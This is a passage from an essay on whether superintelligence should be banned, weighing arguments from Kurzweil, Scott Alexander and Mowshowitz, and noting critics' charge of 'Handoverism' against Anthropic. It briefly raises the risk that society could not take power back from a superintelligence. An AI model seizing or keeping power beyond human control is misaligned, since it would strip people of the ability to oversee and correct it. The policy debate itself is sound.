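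Kurzweil's argument may not require superintelligence. If less capable AI could cure most diseases, the remaining benefits of superintelligence would have to justify the additional risk.

The blogger Scott Alexander has given a different reason, in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker that Torres quotes. Alexander wants to give scientists enough time to make superintelligence safe, and then to build it. He rejects a permanent ban because it would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Avoiding an early grave is a reason that anyone can weigh, provided that superintelligence would protect us from more dangers than it created. The childhood is harder to assess, because we know roughly how children grow up and what a healthy adult is like, but nobody has seen a grown-up civilisation. Alexander has a good point if he means that a ban would deprive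 us of knowledge and happiness, but if he means that civilisations are supposed to grow up, he is relying on something like the authority premise.

Someone who accepts his argument that a ban should not last forever can still support one that lasts fifty years. A society can lift a ban later, but it may not be able to take back power from a superintelligence. By late November 2026, critics were accusing Anthropic of "Handoverism", or planning to give power to AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied at length. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thinks the company has no real plan. He argues that if we can't build superintelligence without either handing over power or doing something even worse to prevent that, perhaps we shouldn't build it.
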